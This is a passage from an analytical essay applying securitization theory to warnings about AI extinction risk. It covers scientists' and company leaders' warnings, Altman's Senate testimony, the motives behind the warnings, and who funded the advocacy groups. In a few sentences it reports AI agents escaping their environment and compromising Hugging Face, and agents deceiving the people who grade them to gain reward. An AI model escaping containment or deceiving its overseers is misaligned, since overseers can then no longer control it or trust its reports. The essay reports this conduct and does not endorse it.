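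Scientists have influenced politics before without claiming certainty. In *Second Only to Nuclear War*, Allan (2017) studies how climate change rose on the international agenda between 1979 and 1988. Allan finds that in 1988 scientists heightened uncertainty about the future by describing the threat as "second only to a global nuclear war", whereas the usual explanation is that they reached agreement and so reduced uncertainty for governments.

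But getting onto the agenda is easier than winning acceptance, which also requires the audience to agree to exceptional measures. A 5% chance of disaster at an unknown date more naturally supports research, testing and insurance. Visible disagreement among scientists also weakens the case for emergency measures much more than the case for paying attention to AI. A politician who does not want to halt an industry can cite a Turing Award winner who calls the danger ridiculous, and voters have no easy way to tell which winner to believe.

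In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research posed an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience agreed that it did before the debate, and the share was only a few percentage points lower afterwards. Mitchell was at least as strong a critic as LeCun, and in a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues she called the claim "very unlikely and speculative". Expert dissent led few in the audience to give up their concern, though people who buy tickets for such a debate are not typical voters, and they were not asked whether they supported any measure.

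### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the most widely read warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with no prize or public reputation, who resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the responses of researchers at the leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Their authority came from what they had seen at work. The warning itself also gave Coxon authority, much as Wæver suggested a successful speech act could, and put him on CNN a day later.

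Coxon's critics therefore attacked his biography. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon is "the real thing technically" but says that Coxon feared advanced AI long before he joined either of his employers. Goertzel, himself an AI researcher, was disputing that Coxon had changed his mind, which was the part of the story that made Coxon look like a reluctant witness. Goertzel's account of Coxon's motives is contested, and even if it is correct, it has no bearing on whether the laboratories can control their systems.

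Established researchers then backed the warning. Paul Christiano, who had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate". This figure was hardly radical, since over a third of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had given an estimate at least that high. The summary at the head of a Chinese news report, 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, overstates Hinton's estimate as above 10%, while the article itself gives his more cautious answer and his remark that the risk is very hard to estimate. On 16 September Hinton addressed a briefing for senators at the Capitol. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*,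 shows him making much the same argument about subgoals as in May 2023.

By then the audience could check a little more of the scientists' warnings. Over the summer, OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bengio had already told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several worries had been only theoretical until the past year. He was speaking at the launch of an international safety report with contributions from 100 experts. On 11 September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio hypothesised that the recent incidents stemmed from how companies train their models.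 The systems first imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward, which can include deceiving the people who grade them. Predicting future catastrophe from present misbehaviour still requires extrapolation, but sceptics now have to explain actual events as well as answer a thought experiment.

In October, Bengio addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained, urging those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (*Bengio*, 2026). He admits in it that for years he minimized his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his own work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. The admission makes his change of mind more believable, but it also means that one of the most qualified people in the world misjudged the danger for years because he was close to it. A month earlier,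 he had urged the public to listen to scientists inside the laboratories, who often see a new model's risks months before its release. Those scientists know the most, but they also have the strongest reasons to believe whatever lets them keep working.

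## Company leaders who warned about their own products

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and kept building more capable models. Securitizing actors usually warn about an outside threat, such as a hostile state, a terrorist group or a virus, but these three warned about what their own companies were trying to make. Their inside knowledge gave them some epistemic authority, but their audience could ask why they did not stop if they believed what they had signed.

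None of these leaders had signed the pause letter. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* in October 2023 that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change and respond with less delay. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee in July that within two or three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. On a podcast in October, he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. Company leaders also spoke to the British prime minister in Downing Street in May, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke to the UN Security Council in July.

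### Altman before the Senate in May 2023

Altman testified to the same subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared. According to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's record, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, read him a line from 2015 in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said he expected the work of the future to be better than today's.

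Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that it was "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction during the hearing.

The harms Altman named were mostly smaller. He called personalized disinformation one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year, and he expected AI to eliminate some jobs. He raised the more extreme dangers when senators asked what a regulator should test for, suggesting checks on whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, or help someone create new biological agents. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he discussed privacy, children, accuracy and cybersecurity at length, and said that the benefits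 of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks".

Altman was warning about his future products much more than the ones on sale. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked why a licensing scheme was needed, he agreed that current models did not require one. He wanted it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and he was not sure how long it would take to reach AGI.

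Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would set up an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He would also have the government set safety tests that a model must pass before release, and require audits by independent experts. He told another senator that it would be easiest to set the licensing threshold by the computing power used in training, but that he would prefer to set it by what a model can do. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as an international precedent.

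This proposal was demanding but still ordinary regulation. Senator Lindsey Graham compared it to the licence needed to build a nuclear power plant. Altman rejected the pause, the only measure on offer that came close to being exceptional. He said that the pause letter was framed wrongly, because safety standards mattered more than a fixed period of time, and that OpenAI had found no reason not to train another model. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time and had no plans to start within six months.

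The senators were unusually friendly. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Graham and Peter Welch wanted an agency to regulate AI. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. When Kennedy asked about his pay, Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI.

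But the senators had doubts about the remedy. Josh Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Blumenthal warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency without enough expertise. He also compared a moratorium to sticking one's head in the sand, and Cory Booker said that nobody was going to pause. Altman had persuaded most of them that AI needed rules, but that falls far short of what securitization theory counts as acceptance.

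### Four explanations for the warnings

The simplest explanation is that the company leaders meant what they said. This makes sense of their conduct only if they believe that AI is dangerous, that others will build it whether or not they do, and that the world is safer if careful companies are among the leaders. Amodei sets out this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a company at the frontier can push its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

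Each step is arguable, especially the claim that a careful competitor slows a race more than it accelerates it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into both races at once, towards safer practices and towards superintelligence, and that even its own practices are far from adequate. But the leaders may have sincerely believed the argument even if it is bad, and they would then have kept training larger models, so their doing so is weak evidence of whether they were sincere. Better evidence would be warnings made before they could profit from them, and a willingness to give something up when safety and revenue conflict.

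Some evidence suggests that the leaders meant their warnings, and some gives reason for doubt. Altman published the line that Blumenthal quoted several months before he co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a framework that committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. However, the companies wrote these frameworks themselves and could rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. That clause could reflect a sincere fear of losing the race, or it could mean that OpenAI's leaders never intended to be bound.

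The second explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Licences and audits cost small and large companies roughly the same, so large companies can afford them more easily. A licensing system would therefore protect OpenAI and Google from new competitors, and frightening people is a way to bring one about. In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" to capture the regulation of AI. His employer, Meta, was giving away models that a licensing system might have restricted, so he had a commercial interest too.

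At the May hearing, Marcus had already warned of rules that look impressive but merely "keep out the little players". Altman had raised much the same problem a moment earlier, saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that startups, open-source projects and independent researchers should have room to work. This counts against the cruder versions of the capture argument, but the exemption would last only while a small company stayed well behind. Any company that caught up would need a licence, and those are the competitors a market leader has most reason to fear.

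If the companies were aiming for regulatory capture, they should have welcomed rules that burdened others and resisted rules that burdened themselves. In June 2023 *Time* reported, citing documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the previous year over the EU's AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a category with heavy obligations. The text the European Parliament adopted that June omitted the automatic label and placed lighter duties on such models. On 24 May, eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

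Altman's position was consistent, since he thought current systems fairly safe and future ones dangerous. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", but he thought Altman was different. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe suggests that Altman was less different than Blumenthal hoped, though it shows only that the company wanted to avoid costs, as most companies do. It is not evidence that OpenAI invented a danger to hurt its rivals.

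The third explanation is that the warnings were advertising. The journalist Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2023 that a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, and that customers and investors will pay for power. The argument has some force, because talk of superintelligence did make the companies' ordinary software seem like an early version of something much bigger. It also explains why executives preferred to talk about distant, spectacular dangers rather than embarrassing current ones, such as chatbots making up court cases.

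But publicity was probably a benefit of the warnings more often than a reason for them. Altman had no AI product to sell when he gave warnings in 2015. In front of the Senate he described GPT-4 in more modest terms, and the senators made the comparisons with the atom bomb. Telling legislators that a product may need a licence, an audit and perhaps a recall is also a risky way to advertise it.

The last explanation is that warnings protect companies from blame. If something goes badly wrong, a company that has warned everyone and asked for rules can say that the government failed to act. If this explanation is right, we would expect leaders to try to spread responsibility and seek legal protection. Altman told Durbin that people who use AI tools, and those who build on them, share responsibility with the developer. But he told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the legal immunity that shields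 social media companies from lawsuits over users' posts, and he agreed that AI companies needed clear responsibility for harm. A public warning is also poor legal protection, because it is evidence that the company knew of the danger.

### Altman's return in 2025

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, as a Coconote transcript renders it. Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous."

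The question was loaded, and few witnesses would defend heavy-handedness. But two years earlier, Altman had asked for a rule that developers must have a licence before releasing a model, which is a form of prior approval. His other answers were similar to this one. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, records that when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards, the three other witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." But he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense, and he called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

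The threat Altman emphasized had changed too. In his prepared statement, in the U.S. Senate record, he still wrote that AI had to be safe and that more capable systems would bring new risks. But he put more emphasis on the danger that an authoritarian version of AI might prevail over an American-led one. "The stakes could not be higher," he wrote. This has the form of a securitizing move, with American leadership and democratic values as the referent object instead of humanity. The measures it supports are data centres, power stations and fewer obstacles for OpenAI. Altman had voiced some of this concern in 2023, when he told Welch that one peril of an agency was slowing American industry while China moved ahead.

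The same statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier testimony. In 2023 he wanted licences because AGI was coming, though perhaps not for a long time. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI before President Trump left office, less than four years away, but he had stopped asking for a licensing agency.

If Altman based his proposals on his beliefs about the danger, a shorter timeline should have made him more insistent, unless he had come to think that safety was easier or that China was the greater danger. Regulatory capture does not explain the change well either, since OpenAI had more serious competitors in 2025 than in 2023 and would have gained more from a barrier against them. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood. That seems right, because in 2023 he proposed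 an agency to senators who wanted one. By 2025 the president had revoked Biden's executive order and the committee chairman wanted light regulation, which Altman then asked for. He may have been equally sincere about the danger both times, but if a speaker changes his remedy to suit his audience, the audience can't rely on him to keep supporting it.

### When self-interest weakens a warning

Hinton's warning was more credible because it went against his own interest, and an older experiment shows the same effect. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments for stronger or weaker courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts but had little effect when he argued for weaker ones.

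A warning is stronger evidence of danger the more likely the speaker is to give it when there is a danger than when there isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that executives who know of a serious danger warn about it 80% of the time, and that those who know of none warn 10% of the time, because a false alarm would hurt their business. A warning is then eight times as likely where there is danger, so a listener who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to about 47%. Now suppose the listener learns that warnings bring publicity and regulation that helps the companies, so that executives who know of no danger would warn 60% of the time. The same warning should then raise the listener's estimate from 10% to only about 13%.

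A hidden interest can badly damage the credibility of a leader's warning. Elon Musk signed the pause letter about two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI. When that became public in April 2023, people could easily see the letter as an attempt to let him catch up. Sam Altman seemed to have no such interest. He told senators that he had no equity in OpenAI, and his written testimony described the company's non-profit control and its caps on investors' profits. Senator Cory Booker called him "a bit of a unicorn", and Gary Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, said that Altman's sincerity was obvious from the next seat. OpenAI removed the profit caps when it restructured in October 2025, which weakened one of its main arguments for being trusted.

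Even in the second case of the calculation, the warning slightly raised the listener's estimate. A self-interested warning may be very weak evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety, because people can profit from warning about real dangers. Many of the people who gave the same warning about AI, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, had no company to protect. Anyone who thinks the executives' motives refute the warning has to explain why these people gave it too.

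A company's motives matter more for judging its proposed remedy than for judging the danger. A listener can accept the danger on the scientists' word and still doubt that the rules a company favours are the best response. Hawley took roughly this position when he agreed that the harms were serious but proposed lawsuits instead of an agency.

### The lawsuit and the delayed training run of 2026

On 12 November 2026 the consumer advocacy organization Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

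The plaintiffs are using the executives' words to seek a court order halting a whole line of research, which the executives never requested. Such an order would be an exceptional measure, even though the plaintiffs are seeking it under an ordinary statute. The companies will find it awkward to call the danger imaginary. They will probably answer that they warned of a risk that careful developers can reduce, which the word "mitigating" in the extinction statement also implied. Whatever the court decides, the suit makes it harder to believe that the warnings were designed to protect the companies legally.

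On 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

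Critics thought Amodei's proposal did far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They want a pause in AI research and development and then an attempt at an international agreement, but Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

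Both sides could be right about the six weeks, because a delay can hurt one company a good deal and barely slow the field if its competitors carry on. Sincerity is better judged by the harm to the company, which makes the delay stronger evidence than anything Altman offered the Senate in 2023. It is not conclusive, since outsiders cannot tell whether the training run would have started in November. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

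Amodei's legislative proposals are also hard to explain as an attempt at capture or legal protection. He wants states to be free in most areas to go further than federal law, and says that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits. He asks for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement, and some way of pacing frontier development as a whole. Limiting how fast companies could improve a lawful product would be much closer to an exceptional measure than issuing the licences Altman proposed. As one of the leading companies, Anthropic would be among the first affected by such a limit, though a limit that slowed every company equally could also preserve its lead.

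## The organizations and funders behind the statements

People had to write the open letters of 2023, recruit signatories and pay the staff who did this work. In securitization theory, such people are functional actors as long as they leave the security claim itself to others. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are hard to classify because they organized other people's warnings and also issued their own.

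### Drafting, signing and release

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

The institute sent the letter out under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early, and pranksters added false names before the institute was ready to publish. The names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun appeared on the list, though LeCun said he had not signed. The Future of Life Institute (2016) says it checks signatures on its open letters through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and review by a data vetting team. Either these checks were not yet running or they failed. The institute then improved its process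 and said that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, but this assurance did not cover the thousands of names below. The Future of Life Institute's *Open Letters* page now shows a total of 31,810 names.

The Center for AI Safety worked with a much shorter list. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the extinction statement. Roose reported that the organizers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and that it then reached several of the major laboratories, where some employees signed. Executives were probably more willing to sign once Hinton had. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

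The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, which is practical for a few hundred people. The statement offered no argument, so its case rested mostly on who had signed it. In its press release, the Center told journalists why the names mattered, pointing out the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, the two most cited computer scientists, and the scientists behind AlphaGo and GPT.

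The organizers headlined their release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which was a stronger claim than the one the scientists had signed. The scientists had signed a sentence that made AI a priority alongside nuclear war, which does not mean that the two risks are equally large.

### Who was making the claim?

The Future of Life Institute was a securitizing actor because its staff wrote the claim. It repeated the claim after the six months requested in the letter had passed, when its *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) warned that the AI arms race "risks global disaster". The Center for AI Safety was also a securitizing actor. Hendrycks signed the extinction statement and told the Australian broadcaster ABC, as Vincent reports, that "AI poses serious risks of human extinction".

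Checking signatures and briefing reporters are functional work even when the people doing them also give the warning, so it makes more sense to classify acts than organizations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has sat on the institute's board since its founding, was a functional actor when he gave it money and made a securitizing move when he signed the pause letter. Elon Musk also paid for some of the institute's early work and later signed the letter.

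Donors who only gave money are functional actors in the original, broader sense of the term. A narrower definition covers only those who endorse or oppose a securitization on behalf of others, which fits lobbyists and campaign committees better than philanthropists.

### Where the money came from

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 for a research grant programme. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the organization's tax filings, shows contributions of between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, and under $500,000 in 2020. In 2021, the institute recorded contributions of $670.5 million.

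Nearly all of this must have come from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave the institute a large holding of the Shiba Inu token. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, Buterin had expected the institute to cash out no more than $10 million to $25 million, but it received about $500 million. When the pause letter appeared, Reuters, citing the EU's transparency register, reported that the Musk Foundation was the institute's main funder, though by then Musk's donations were a small fraction of Buterin's.

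The Future of Life Institute kept the fortune on its own books only briefly. Its *Statements of Financial Position* record $372.7 million in grants to other charitable organizations in 2022 and $150.8 million in investment losses. In 2023, the year of the pause letter, the institute spent $5.4 million on its own programmes and $9.9 million on grants, and it ended the year with net assets of $1.2 million.

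The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025. Its *Financial Statements* show that one donor supplied 99% of that year's revenue, and that $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute's *Finances* page says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment and that endowment funds covered the year's shortfall. Lightcone therefore probably holds the endowment, and Buterin's tokens probably still pay for most of the institute's work. The institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, more than it spent on all its own programmes in 2023.

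The institute says that Buterin has no role in its decisions. He now says that he is no longer closely aligned with the institute, which in his view has moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. His criticism makes the institute's claim somewhat more credible, since a donor who controlled it would probably not need to complain about its direction. Tallinn takes part in decisions as one of five directors, but the institute gives no figure for his past donations. It says it accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

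The Center for AI Safety depended heavily on its main known funder, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and says it has directed more than $4 billion to all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million six months before the extinction statement. Three more grants brought the total to about $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy made the last in October 2023, less than five months after the statement, and called it an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

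| Open Philanthropy grant to | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for safety work | 2017 | $30 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | 2019 and 2021 | $97 million |
| First group of Horizon fellows | 2022 | nearly $3 million |
| Center for AI Safety, general support | November 2022 | $5.16 million |
| Center for AI Safety, general support | April 2023 | $4.03 million |
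| RAND, for work on AI and biosecurity | April and May 2023 | $15.5 million |
| Center for AI Safety, exit grant | October 2023 | $1.87 million |

### The *Politico* investigations

The grants to think tanks and fellows became a public issue on 13 October 2023, when *Politico* published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for three senators close to the majority leader's plans for AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearings with Altman and Bengio.

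The arrangement was legal, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows too. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. Bordelon also found many personal and financial ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, an Open Philanthropy official sat on the company's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

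Those named denied that money had bought influence over policy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organization had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND and the Georgetown centre said funders did not influence their findings.

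The denial about screening slightly oversimplifies the record. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later web page dropped the language.

*Politico* had published a similar investigation in London a month earlier, Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. Bordelon briefly repeated its theme, writing that researchers linked to effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and some of its members prioritize preventing human extinction.

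There is independent evidence of access to the British government. Its Frontier AI Taskforce named the Center for AI Safety as a partner in September 2023, and *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) describes a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that passes advice from scholars of existential risk to British officials. But access falls far short of dominating policy, and belonging to the same movement is weaker evidence of influence than paid employment.

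### Three separate charges

Critics of this funding often conflate the claims that it created the concern about extinction, that it amplified that concern, and that it hid the funders' interests. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's money had paid for more than warnings about risks. The organization told Fortune (2025) that "leaders across the political spectrum" shared its view that AI posed unprecedented risks. That is a fair answer to the first claim, but it does not address the other two.

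To show that money created the concern, a critic would need evidence that people adopted it after the grants arrived, or would have dropped it without them. The timing counts against that explanation. Krueger was already worried in 2012, two years before the Future of Life Institute existed, and he recalls that researchers feared discussing extinction would hurt their careers. Hinton did not need a grant. Grants also cannot explain why so many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 took the risk seriously.

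A weaker version of the charge is more plausible: very rich donors can decide which worries researchers build careers on, without changing anyone's mind. Cremer and Kemp point out that the academic study of existential risk relies disproportionately on such donors, who often also hold advisory positions. Testing whether donors have this effect would mean comparing researchers who received the money with similar ones who did not, preferably starting before the grants began.

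It is much easier to establish that funding amplified the warnings. The Center for AI Safety had the staff to organize a statement because it had funding. It is unclear how much difference the amplification made. It would help to know whether senators with Horizon fellows moved further towards regulating advanced AI than similar senators without them. Josh Hawley wrote a licensing plan with Blumenthal, and Bordelon mentions no fellow in Hawley's office. Mitt Romney said that testimony from a RAND researcher and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", but he was presumably already frightened before he heard it.

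The wider public seems to have heard less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite both open letters and the Bletchley summit. This finding supports their own recommendation that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead, and people can worry about something without searching for it. Still, if funding amplified the warning, it probably did so mostly among officials and journalists. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also claims that fears about extinction often drew attention away from more immediate harms. Proving this would require an estimate of how much attention those harms would otherwise have received.

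By 2026 the Future of Life Institute also had allies with their own members and money. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists more than 40 organizations as supporters alongside the institute, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Public Citizen also supports it, although in September 2023 it helped hold a congressional briefing that emphasized the civil rights problems of existing AI. The institute gave away $26.7 million in 2025, so it would be useful to know which of its allies it also funds, although a large union can form its own position without the institute's help.

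The charge of hidden interests holds only if someone had an interest, concealed it and supported a policy that served it. Moskovitz and Tallinn both had interests. Tallinn led the 2021 investment in Anthropic, and in 2023 he signed a letter asking for a pause that would have constrained its larger rival, OpenAI, the most.

The evidence of concealment is mixed. Lazzaro (2023) summarized Bordelon's article as showing "covert" influence, but Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and Bordelon found fellows' placements and at least one fellow's previous job on Horizon's website. However, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a detailed licensing proposal and told recipients that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members. He asked the recipients to keep the proposal and his name off the public internet. RAND said the document was not yet final.

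Later reporting shows that such arrangements can easily look worse than they are. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes how Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan, from its Open Philanthropy-funded centre, while he worked in the White House. But the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

The charge is weakest in its link to policy. Critics saw licensing as regulatory capture in favour of Anthropic and OpenAI, while Levine replied that the rules would burden the largest companies most. Yet in June 2023 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, was arguing against a policy promoted by experts at think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded. This makes a coordinated scheme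 unlikely, but the conflict of interest remains, and legislators should know who pays their advisers regardless of what they advise.

### Money on the other side

Companies that opposed strict rules also had plenty of money. Meta reported spending $19.3 million on federal lobbying in 2023, more than Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety in total, although that spending covered many subjects besides AI. By 2024 Meta and IBM were leading a loose campaign against tight regulation of frontier AI, with support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Their lobbyists fit the narrower definition of a functional actor well, since they opposed a securitization on behalf of paying clients.

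In 2025 the industry turned to elections. Trippenbach and colleagues note the creation of several super PACs to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own super PACs. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

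Leading the Future began with about eight times what the Center for AI Safety had received from Open Philanthropy. Opponents of regulation have not always had more money, since Buterin's gift alone was several times larger than Leading the Future's initial funding. But most of the philanthropic money went into research, training and endowments, which influence politics slowly if at all. A super PAC can spend its money against a particular legislator before the next election, a threat that even legislators with no view on human extinction can understand.

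## What counts as an audience and as acceptance

Legislators, voters, civil servants and foreign governments all heard the warnings of 2023, but scholars have never agreed on which listeners count as a speaker's audience, or on how to tell whether that audience has accepted what the speaker says.

*'Securitization' revisited* calls the audience one of the theory's least developed concepts and quotes Wæver's own admission that the term needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". What counts as acceptance is no clearer. In her work on human and drug trafficking in post-Soviet Central Asia, Jackson took a change of policy as a sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, and governments change them for many reasons.

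Part of the problem is that the theory grew out of two incompatible ideas. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", a line that Baele and Thomson quote. On this view, a leader's declaration is enough by itself, whatever the audience thinks. The Copenhagen School's 1998 book made success depend on the audience's agreement, which means a declaration can fail.

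### Formal, moral and political support

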